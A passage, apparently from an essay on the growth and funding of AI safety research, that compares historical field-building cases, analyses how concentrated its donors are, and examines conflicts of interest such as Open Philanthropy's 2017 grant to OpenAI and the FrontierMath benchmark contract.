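Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the theory, objects that these propositions are generalisations about helpful conditions and explain little about how particular institutions or networks produced a particular change. The propositions also don't require the movement to be right, so a field could meet all four conditions for a while with an idea that later turns out to be false. Frickel himself rejects the belief that the best new ideas drive science. He told Muehlhauser in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual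 movements* (2014), that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, and that a good idea is necessary but not enough.

The accounts raise different questions about a field whose main donor has just left. Crane's raises the question of whether the field still has good problems to work on, and Mullins's whether enough former students have posts that the donor doesn't pay for. On Frickel and Gross's theory, the most important questions are whether the field can find other resources and whether researchers in neighbouring fields now want its results.

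### A field that lasted and a field that stalled

Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel while working at MIRI and later studied the history of field-building for Open Philanthropy. He chose the cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) partly for their resemblance to AI risk research as it looked in mid-2016. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases more quickly.

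Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants raised new moral problems, and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated, damaged trust in the profession. Most doctors did not want to spend their time on these problems, but theologians, philosophers and others began to study them full time and called themselves bioethicists.

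Foundations paid for much of the early work in bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and published what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report on research with human subjects and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, there were bioethicists available to advise them.

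Hospitals and medical schools then created a demand for bioethics that no longer depended on the foundations. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and teachers used the bioethicists' textbook because doctors had hardly written any. In 1988, the body that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have an ethics committee or an equivalent. The field also continued after its original approach changed. Early bioethicists were more religious and less utilitarian than doctors, but many today are openly utilitarian.

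Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks, but isn't sure, that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. The funders were also lucky that American doctors had left medical ethics open to outsiders. In Europe, the medical profession kept its authority over the subject, and bioethicists remained less important there, although they faced the same new technologies.

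Molecular nanotechnology had no such opening. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines, called assemblers, that would build almost anything by bonding atoms together precisely. He and others have promoted the idea since the mid-1980s, but it never attracted much funding or scientific attention. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law on the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme. Drexler was largely shut out of it, and the money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is this kind of work, so counting papers that use the word would greatly overstate the success of Drexler's field.

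The simplest explanation is that assemblers may not be feasible. Muehlhauser suggests that their advocates may also have made things worse. They appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of chemists, the people they most needed to recruit. Chemists resented the publicity and worked to keep the advocates out. Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later. Biologists who study low temperatures changed their society's rules to exclude supporters of cryonics. His account of this dispute comes from one of those supporters, and he is very unsure whether such opposition slowed either field.

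Both fields survived for decades, largely on philanthropists' money. A research community can thus survive on the support of a few loyal donors without persuading anyone outside it, so survival alone is weak evidence that it is durable.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Molecular biology got its name from a funder, Warren Weaver, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme. In 1938 he used the term for the study of living things with new instruments from physics and chemistry. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, credits him as the first to use it for a broad research programme. The foundation had also brought Delbrück to the California Institute of Technology on a fellowship in 1937.

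The field that grew up under this name rejected one of the main assumptions of the 1930s, that genes were made of protein. William Astbury at Leeds, who carried out Weaver's kind of programme most explicitly, put proteins at the centre of his work. Experiments in 1944 pointed to DNA as the genetic material, and others in the following years strengthened the case. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick published DNA's structure. Molecular biologists gave up the assumption about protein but kept the instruments and the aim of explaining how living things work through the structure of their molecules.

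For years, many biochemists thought that sets of enzymes determined the order of amino acids in a protein, while others thought the cell copied it from a template. The template theory won, and three of the scientists who helped establish the modern account had started out on the other side. They could abandon a theory without leaving science because their skills were useful under either one.

Molecular biology does badly on some of the markers. Olby wrote in 1990 that it had no societies or international congresses, and that most university departments of molecular biology were attempts to bring existing departments together. Even the *Journal of Molecular Biology* began because a publisher suggested it. But molecular biologists had major laboratories in Cambridge and Paris, and enough influence to get government money for their work. A field can therefore last without a full set of its own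 institutions if its members have secure places in other disciplines.

The Rockefeller Foundation's effect on molecular biology is hard to isolate, because physicists were already moving into biology and biochemists supplied many of the essential techniques. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* dates the field's origins to the 1930s and 1940s and its establishment in institutions to the 1950s and 1960s, so early funders waited about 20 years for a secure discipline.

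### What cases chosen afterwards can show

Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. Histories of successful fields support this less than they seem to, because they leave out the fields that failed. Suppose people try to start 100 fields, and 20 last. If 18 of those 20 held workshops, and so did 72 of the 80 that disappeared, the share is 90% in both groups, and workshops made no visible difference. A historian who studied only the 20 survivors might still conclude that workshops helped.

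Muehlhauser's method was likely to favour fields that survived, because he preferred cases with good sources and people write fewer books about fields that vanished. He included two that stalled, and Frickel and Gross also used failed movements in developing their theory. But when a failed field's central claim is doubtful, it is hard to tell whether poor strategy or a poor idea held it back.

Hindsight also distorts the story of a single field. Olby describes how later writers credited the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* with drawing physicists into biology, partly because it mentions a hereditary code. But the passage on the code is short, and readers at the time thought the book was mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics. Historians disagree about how much of molecular biology came from the phage group, on which Mullins based his account. A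 history of AI safety written in 2050 will probably give most space to whatever had worked by then.

Single cases are better for showing that something is possible or unnecessary. Molecular biology, for example, shows that a field can last without its own societies. Comparisons within a case can show more. In bioethics, America and Europe had much the same technology, but their medical professions behaved differently. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he would like more explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries, and a systematic record of when movements begin and end.

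### A genealogy of AI safety's research directions

AI safety's closest equivalent to such a record is the 2026 genealogy that also supplied the earlier figures on reinforcement learning from human feedback. It covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions. Events include grants, foundings, publications and closures, and each has a year, direction, source and level of confidence. Separate keyword searches count preprints in 23 directions. A combined search, which counts each safety preprint only once, returned 351 for 2021 and 3,813 for 2025.

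The compiler found that research directions are rarely abandoned entirely. Some grow, as interpretability has, and some become part of ordinary machine learning, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Others get less attention than they once did, such as agent foundations, MIRI's former subject.

The genealogy's most striking claim is that money and scientific attention rarely arrive together, and that one tends to follow the other by years. The main comparison behind it is this ratio for each direction:

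gap = preprints ÷ (average preprints per dollar across the field × dollars granted to the direction)

Interpretability has a gap of about 37 because the genealogy lists only about $1 million in grants for it. Governance has a gap below 1, which means it has more money than its number of preprints would suggest.

This ratio can't show whether the money or the preprints came first. If two directions each have 100 preprints and $10 million, their ratios are the same even if the money came five years before the preprints in one and five years after them in the other. Testing the claim would require comparing yearly funding with yearly preprint counts at different time lags. The yearly charts show some gaps in timing, but most directions have too few grants for a reliable comparison.

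The funding data are also very incomplete. The genealogy includes 79 grants worth $764 million, while Manifund's database lists more than four times that amount. The figures behind the gap exclude both AI companies' spending on interpretability and private investment. The genealogy separately records a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, which would be enough to close the gap if it were counted.

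The compiler's further conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful. By its own figures, Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and 2025, while the genealogy lists about $339 million from all governments in all years. Some of the government entries are announced budgets, such as the full £59 million for Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, parts of which ARIA later cancelled.

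The keyword counts can also mislead about timing. "Agent foundations" barely appears in preprints before 2024 because the term is newer than the research, so funding for it seems to come years before the science. Dropping the word "interpretability" from one search cut its results severalfold. The compiler warns about these problems and adds that recent years contain more events partly because they were easier to search. The genealogy is therefore useful for learning what happened and when, but not for measuring how closely money and research follow each other.

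### AI safety against the markers

Nobody appears to have counted how many people in AI safety have permanent posts. Government institutes pay their staff from taxes, but most technical organisations are only a few years old and many depend on short grants. A permanent contract at an AI company secures a salary, though the company can still move the employee to other work.

The longer people stay, the fewer recruits the field needs. If the field's 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 are counted as 1,100 people, it needs 220 recruits a year to stay the same size when a fifth leave each year, but only 55 when a twentieth leave. After three years with no recruits, about 560 people would remain in the first case and 940 in the second. Longer posts would therefore protect the field against a break in funding better than another year of fast recruitment would.

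AI safety has many newcomers, but there is less evidence of a steady supply of doctoral students. Most fellowships last only weeks or months, though short courses can help build a lasting field. Delbrück's summer course on phage research, which began in 1945, brought many scientists into the subject. Most already had scientific training and a university to return to, whereas many AI safety fellows are still looking for a job. Some alumni now mentor others, as Mullins's model would predict for a field that is becoming a specialty. A count of doctoral students by supervisor would show whether the same is happening in universities.

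Some AI safety research gets outside review, but the share is unknown. General machine learning conferences accept safety papers, and some grant programmes use expert reviewers. But the count of 3,813 preprints in 2025 measures output rather than reviewed work, since anyone can post a preprint before it is reviewed. Many researchers also publish on forums where most readers already share their concerns.

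AI safety research is strongest at producing results that others build on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now so widely used that it would remain in use even if every AI safety organisation closed. This is weak evidence that the safety community itself is strong, though, because many people who work on the method simply want better chatbots. Biochemists absorbed much of molecular biology in a similar way, but molecular biologists already had strong laboratories of their own. Interpretability may be better evidence of the safety community's strength, because it is still a recognisable safety topic and preprints on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025.

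AI safety has some examples of public self-criticism, such as MIRI's verdict on its 2017 research effort and Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 grants. According to Muehlhauser, donors to the American conservative legal movement went further. A 1980 report for one of them criticised almost everything the movement had built, and by the 1990s many foundations had moved their money to groups that followed the report's advice.

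Admitting that a strategy failed is easier than finding out that a result is false. Biologists had long assumed that the four units of DNA always occurred in equal amounts, which made DNA seem too simple to carry genes. In 1949 Erwin Chargaff measured DNA from several species and showed that the amounts differed. Interpretability researchers can similarly test one another's claims on open-weight models. Claims about systems that don't exist yet are much harder to check, and so are results from closed models, especially when a company decides what its staff can publish.

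AI safety has already been through small versions of the losses a lasting research community must survive. The Alignment Research Center carried on under Jacob Hilton after its founder left for government. The field kept growing after FTX's money disappeared, though Coefficient Giving was still funding it. It has also moved away from its first favoured approach. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of the genealogy's events from 2005 to 2013 (about six of nine) and 6% from 2024 to mid-2026 (about five of 82). That work became a small part of a much larger field without clearly shrinking.

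When AI safety changed its approach, some people lost their place in the field, including MIRI's agent foundations team. Biochemists who had backed the wrong theory of protein synthesis, by contrast, kept their laboratories and helped develop the right one. In AI safety, newcomers did much of the work that replaced agent foundations, and the field could make that change only because donors and companies were willing to fund them.

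## Dependence on a few donors

In 2025 one organisation, Coefficient Giving, chose who received nearly three quarters of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Funding concentration is how much of a field's money comes from a few sources. It is separate from whether the field has enough money. A field with $1 billion from two donors is more concentrated than one with $10 million from 20 donors. Even in a field with many donors, an institute can depend on one if the others don't like its work.

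### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to describe how far a few firms dominate a market, takes every funder into account by adding up their squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A field with one funder has an index of 1, and a field with ten equal funders has an index of 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same index. The table applies this to Manifund's figures from November 2026. The figure in the row for all others is the sum of each funder's squared share.

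| Funder | Share in 2025 | Squared | Expected share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 0.522 | 54.0% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.6% | 0.011 | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | 5.3% | 0.003 | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6.2% | 0.004 | 3.5% | 0.001 |
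| All others | 5.7% | 0.001 | 7.5% | 0.001 |
| Index | | 0.54 | | 0.33 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the field went from the equivalent of just under two equal-sized funders to about three. Coefficient more than doubled its giving, but the other funders' combined giving grew faster, from about $157 million to $852 million. If Coefficient had stopped giving in 2025, the others would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep total funding the same. In 2026 they would have to give 2.2 times as much.

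The fall is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 2026 column consists largely of targets and estimates. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the index 0.42. Manifund's summer figures, which had a higher estimate for Longview and fewer small funders, give 56% and 0.38. Some of the money also appears in two rows.

Including company and government spending would change the result more. If three AI companies had each spent $200 million on safety research in 2025, counting that money would cut Coefficient's share to 35% and the index to 0.22. But an independent institute can't apply for money from a company's internal budget, so the philanthropic figures better describe its dependence on donors.

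When AI safety research depends on a few donors, an institute may suddenly lose its income, applicants may shape their work to suit one funder's taste, and a group that the funder rejects may have no other source of money.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has lost a major funder once, within days, when the FTX Future Fund closed in November 2022. The fund had opened that February as part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to *Future Fund*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. It had made grants worth about $100 million when it closed, but only part of that went to AI safety because the fund supported work on humanity's long-term prospects in general.

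The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November in an open letter, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). They expected that the fund would be "unable to honor" many committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them, while others tried to return their grants before anyone ordered them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. A researcher who had received half of a year's salary could lose the other half, and FTX's creditors might also want the first half back.

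The managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts that it made before it failed. Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, asked a court to approve a $22.5 million settlement. According to *Habryka's quick takes*, this was everything the charity had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. Someone replied only that the money was already secured and that the charity's projects would not have to contribute. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had spent its FTX money by early 2023. It asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, and Open Philanthropy declined.

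Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to fill the gap, but its first response was to pause most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Its own capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and it now expected far more applicants. The pause ended around December. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, explained how Open Philanthropy had set a new standard for grants:

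1. Staff ranked nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some from funders associated with FTX.
2. They estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital was to last 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5%, spending 8% of the original capital each year would use it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would use it up in about 50.
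3. They divided the ranking into tiers and chose a cutoff that fitted the budget.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent grants by value would have met the new standard outright, and another 30% only under certain conditions, such as needing little investigation. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have met it was 55%. He expected total spending to stay level or rise, but also expected to end support for more projects than usual. A researcher who had never received FTX money could therefore lose a renewal partly because FTX had failed.

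After FTX's funding ended, some readers urged Open Philanthropy to spend more for a year or so, because if returns to spending diminish, losing a large funder makes each remaining dollar more valuable. Others replied that not everything FTX had funded was worth saving, and that giving people three months' money to move on might be better than funding a weak project for another year.

In its call for applications from stranded grantees, Open Philanthropy said it would apply its usual standard but take the benefits of continuity into account. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants, and it offered no insurance against recovery claims. One commenter pointed out that insurance might attract such claims, since creditors are more likely to sue someone who can pay.

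The rescue grants on record include $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recommended to help individual grantees change careers, and $350,000 over three years that it gave the University of Maryland for research on how neural networks generalise. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to organisations separately, and nobody appears to have published the total or counted the projects that ended.

The Future Fund's brief existence probably also delayed the search for other donors. In the comments on Alexander Berger's *Linkpost* (2024), Dustin Moskovitz recalled that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with many funders. Another commenter had discouraged people from taking well-paid jobs to fund donations, and largely regretted it after 2022.

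### The withdrawal of 2024

Applicants can lose a funder that still has plenty of money. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said its leaders had spread themselves too thin and wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. It added that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

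A small share of a large foundation's budget can make up most of a small research area's funding. For a foundation that gives $500 million a year, 5% is $25 million, about four times what Manifund distributed in 2025.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it excluded. Commenters on *Linkpost* named wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Habryka reported that Good Ventures had also excluded Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. Moskovitz declined to give details because he thought they would invite more arguments and attacks. Without a published list, other donors can't easily fill the gaps.

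Moskovitz objected that bad publicity, which many readers took to be the reason, was too narrow an explanation. Every grant also used up his attention and energy, he wrote, and he felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. He feared that digital minds research would make worries about AI safety look like worries about conscious machines, but he didn't think it was worthless and hoped another donor would pay for it. He also wrote that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement, so convincing its staff was no longer enough.

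Lightcone lost such a donor when Open Philanthropy withdrew. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had recommended $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, according to its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023). After the withdrawal, only one of Lightcone's three biggest funders remained, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Lightcone's account, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still considered LessWrong well worth funding.

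Lightcone survived the exclusion, and two years later Moskovitz was among the first donors to Habryka's Lightcone Commons. But Lightcone had a well-known forum and another major donor, which most rejected applicants lack.

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, replaced part of the funding it lost from Good Ventures, which had supported much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, a forum discussion a few months later, someone from the nonprofit wrote that another donor, the Navigation Fund, would support its insect research through 2026. Its other animal projects had no secure funding. Its research on digital minds had received some money but no long-term commitment. The animal work lies outside AI safety, but a safety group in an equally small area could be in the same position.

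In October 2025, Berger's team reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding some of these areas: digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller ones. This reversal was fairly quick for a foundation, but it would have come too late for a group with six months of savings.

### Work that suits the funder

Researchers who tailor their plans to a funder leave few traces, because nobody records the projects they decided not to propose. An example shows why they might do it. Suppose a researcher can propose a conventional project worth 1 unit of good or an unusual one worth 2. The only funder has a 50% chance of accepting the conventional project and a 10% chance of accepting the unusual one. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.2, so she proposes the conventional project. If she could also apply to three more funders who judge independently, each with a 50%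 chance of accepting the conventional project and a 20% chance of accepting the unusual one, the expected values would be 0.94 and 1.08, so the unusual project would be the better choice.

The best evidence of this concerns the people who recommend grants. Habryka told Moskovitz that the withdrawal had made people at Open Philanthropy more cautious, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a "chilling effect". He had not intended it and said he would try to reduce it. Neither man said how many grants were affected, but the admission is significant because it comes from the donor. Unwritten limits may also affect more people than published ones, since people who don't know exactly where a limit is tend to stay well away from it.

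Habryka went further and argued that Open Philanthropy would hardly fund anything associated with the American right. One commenter in the same discussion of lost funding called this false but gave no evidence. Another pointed to a 2021 grant for criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union, but that grant predates the withdrawal and was unrelated to AI. Good Ventures later became open to a "wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy, which suggests that there had been a limit, though perhaps a less strict one than Habryka described.

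A dominant funder can also influence whether other funders emerge. Habryka had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, an earlier attempt to help more donors give. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had discouraged this work and declined to fund it after a six-month delay. A commenter replied that Jaan Tallinn was the natural funder for these projects, since they mainly distributed his money. The commenter added that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy would not have been independent of it. Moskovitz said he regretted any discouragement and also wanted more funders.

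### The case for one large funder

Coefficient's billion dollars was not taken from smaller donors, and without Coefficient the field might not have received it. If Coefficient stopped giving in 2026, the Herfindahl index of donor concentration would fall from 0.33 to 0.18, but the field would lose more than half its philanthropic money. A lower index is therefore desirable only if it comes from new donors.

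One expert funder can also act faster than a group of small ones and commit for longer. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving approved grants quickly and funded some for several years. An institute that needed $10 million from ten donors would have to persuade each of them and might still not know whether it could hire. But a single donor can lose interest, so an institute with a three-year grant has three years to find another funder in case the grant isn't renewed.

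A dominant funder can also hold back harmful projects. One commenter on *Linkpost* argued that losing this check is one of the main drawbacks of having more funders, and thought that some of the projects FTX had funded so quickly had damaged effective altruism's reputation. This is the unilateralist's curse again. It is a serious concern for dangerous projects, but it does little to justify leaving a theorist whose work is harmless but unfashionable with only one place to apply.

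### New donors with the same advisers

Coefficient has been trying to bring in other donors. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, linked this to Good Ventures nearing the level of spending its founders had planned. Tuna told Stanford PACS that in 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and herself, across all its causes.

Having other donors protects applicants against only some risks. If Moskovitz loses his fortune or his interest in a subject, Coefficient's staff can take a good proposal to someone else. That would have helped in 2024, when the donor, not the staff, made the decision. Moskovitz wrote that his power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other funders, not from his vote on its board.

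When Coefficient's staff reject a proposal, having more clients won't help the applicant if those clients rely on the same staff's assessment. After FTX's collapse, Bastian Stern, who worked at Open Philanthropy, invited large donors either to contribute to its rescue effort or to have particular applications forwarded to them. Forwarding protects applicants more because donors can disagree with the staff.

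Suppose an applicant approaches five donors, each with a 30% chance of saying yes. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 83%. If all five follow one adviser, it is 30%. If three follow that adviser and the other two decide independently, it is 66%, so having even two independent donors more than doubles the applicant's chance.

The same test can be applied to the whole field. If every donor behind Longview and Astralis followed Coefficient's advice, one group of staff would in effect control 70% of the money expected for 2026, and the index would rise from 0.33 to 0.52, almost its level in 2025. There is no evidence that these donors do so, and Longview has its own grantmakers. Still, counting donors can overstate how widely funding decisions are shared, because several donors may follow the same advice.

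By November 2026, new or newly important funders included the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and Jan Beckers's GTR fund. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but Manifund's list had no separate entry for them. Some of their money may already be reaching the field through other funders.

These donors may judge proposals differently, but they could still run short of money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, and the wealth of Anthropic's co-founders depends on Anthropic's, so a fall in the value of AI companies could reduce giving from both. Meta's shares fell in 2022, the year FTX collapsed, so the remaining large funder was cutting back just when grantees needed it. A year's spending in reserve would protect an institute whichever donor failed. Few institutes can save that much because grants in this field usually cover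 little more than the cost of the work, as one commenter on the 2024 withdrawal observed.

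## Personal ties and conflicts of interest

An applicant with only a few possible funders often knows someone who works for one of them. Many staff at Coefficient Giving belong to the communities it funds or have close friends or relatives in them. Coefficient considers these ties a useful source of information but also a source of conflicts of interest, which it defines as actual or perceived clashes between someone's private interests and their official duties.

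A person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. A grantmaker whose sister runs an institute has a conflict as soon as the institute applies for a grant, even if the grantmaker judges the application fairly. Bias is skewed judgement, and it can occur without any private interest, as when a theorist underrates experiments. Corruption is knowingly using a position for private gain, for example by approving the sister's grant in return for part of the money. A conflict makes bias more likely, but it doesn't prove that anyone was biased or corrupt.

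### What close ties are good for

In 1988 the sociologist James Coleman described how New York's diamond merchants hand one another bags of valuable stones to examine in private, with no insurance against theft. The merchants live near one another, intermarry and worship together, so anyone who swapped a stone would lose family and community ties as well as business. Coleman called this kind of network closed. People who deal with the same person also know each other, so they can share what they learn and refuse to work with anyone who cheats. A researcher in a small field who exaggerates results to one institute takes a similar risk.

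Close ties also make vetting faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to assess someone he already knew than a stranger. Some skills are hard to learn from papers. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone, without contact with people who had already built one.

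In 2004 Ronald Burt, another sociologist, reported on several hundred managers at an American electronics company. Senior managers gave higher ratings to the ideas of those who had contacts in groups that otherwise rarely interacted. Able managers may attract more varied contacts, so the study doesn't prove that the contacts improved their ideas. Still, it suggests that a grantmaker with ten friends in Berkeley would learn more from a first contact among power engineers than from an eleventh friend in Berkeley.

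A person who connects a funder with an AI company can be useful to both, but also has divided loyalties. Open Philanthropy deliberately created such a connection in 2017.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the funder instead proposed giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend on any of its work, and having Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, join OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

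Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It wanted to work closely with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the technology and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this best. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, such an organisation would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. A partnership could also create more jobs in safety research and make the subject more respectable.

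Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties may have affected the advice behind the grant as well as the decision. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind. At least two of its advisers worked for OpenAI, though it didn't name the ones it had relied on, and it also consulted other AI companies and safety groups. Karnofsky also had formal power over grants, which in 2016 needed both his and Cari Tuna's approval. If that was still the rule in early 2017, the grant needed the approval of someone who lived with two OpenAI employees and was about to join its board.

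Given these facts, the grant may still have been a good decision by people who knew OpenAI unusually well. Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI could become extraordinarily important, but that doesn't show whether the grant made AI safer.

Critics think the grant may have sped up AI development. In a forum discussion, one of them assumed that each $1 million OpenAI spent on research had an independent 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On that assumption, the $30 million grant alone would give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI could raise $100 million elsewhere, the grant would increase the chance from 63% to 73%. If it could raise $1 billion elsewhere, the grant would make almost no difference.

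A defender on the funder's side, who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, rejected the comparison. In this person's experience, investors in AI research responded to signs of progress short of a breakthrough. OpenAI's original backers had also offered up to $1 billion, at least in theory. The defender thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding before 2019 and created its for-profit company earlier. A critic asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had equally good alternatives. The defender answered that young organisations normally offer seats to major backers.

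The benefits are harder to assess. The defender said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can't check either claim. Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years but doesn't appear to have published one.

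The Amodeis later became vice-presidents at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help shape its safety strategy. Anthropic hadn't announced the appointment when Fortune (2025) reported it the following month. A few closely connected people have therefore had influence at the largest funder and at two leading AI companies, though this doesn't show what anyone intended in 2017.

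Outsiders know about the 2017 ties because Open Philanthropy published them. Five months after announcing the grant, it generally stopped publishing such ties and removed most of its earlier disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some of these disclosures had unnecessarily invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to tell the people who approved grants about any ties. A grantmaker today could therefore have similar ties to an applicant without the public finding out.

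### Friends, partners and housemates

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that nearly every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. METR's founder and several of its researchers previously worked at leading AI companies, and it has also hired people from Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours.

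Christiano has worked at OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and the American government's AI safety institute. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Transformer reports that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The field was tiny for years and needed people who understood both the models and the risks, so it would produce some careers like his even without favouritism.

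Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith. The article is good evidence that the field has many conflicts of interest and that outsiders may distrust it, but it gives no example of a friendship changing a grant or a report. Transformer also has a conflict of interest, because its funder belongs to the social circle that the article criticises. Transformer disclosed the funding and published the criticism, which is evidence against heavy pressure from the funder, though readers can't know what it chose not to investigate.

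Friendships could influence funding decisions without anyone noticing. A grantmaker might hesitate to reject a housemate's project because they would still have to live together. A grantmaker's friends also hear about new funding sooner and know which arguments the grantmaker finds convincing. Nobody appears to have compared grants to friends with grants to strangers, so the size of these effects is unknown.

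Personal ties can also harm people even when the grants are sensible. *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023) points out that ordinary workplace rules don't cover someone whose whole social circle sees them as a source of money. It recommends that grantmakers not date people they have funded. If a close relationship already exists, the programme should tell the applicant that someone else will decide on any future application. Otherwise the applicant may feel that ending the relationship would put her income at risk.

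### Evaluators and the companies they assess

There is better evidence of a problem in the case of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. OpenAI had paid Epoch to write 300 of the problems and owned them. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model the next month. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while the previous best was 2%.

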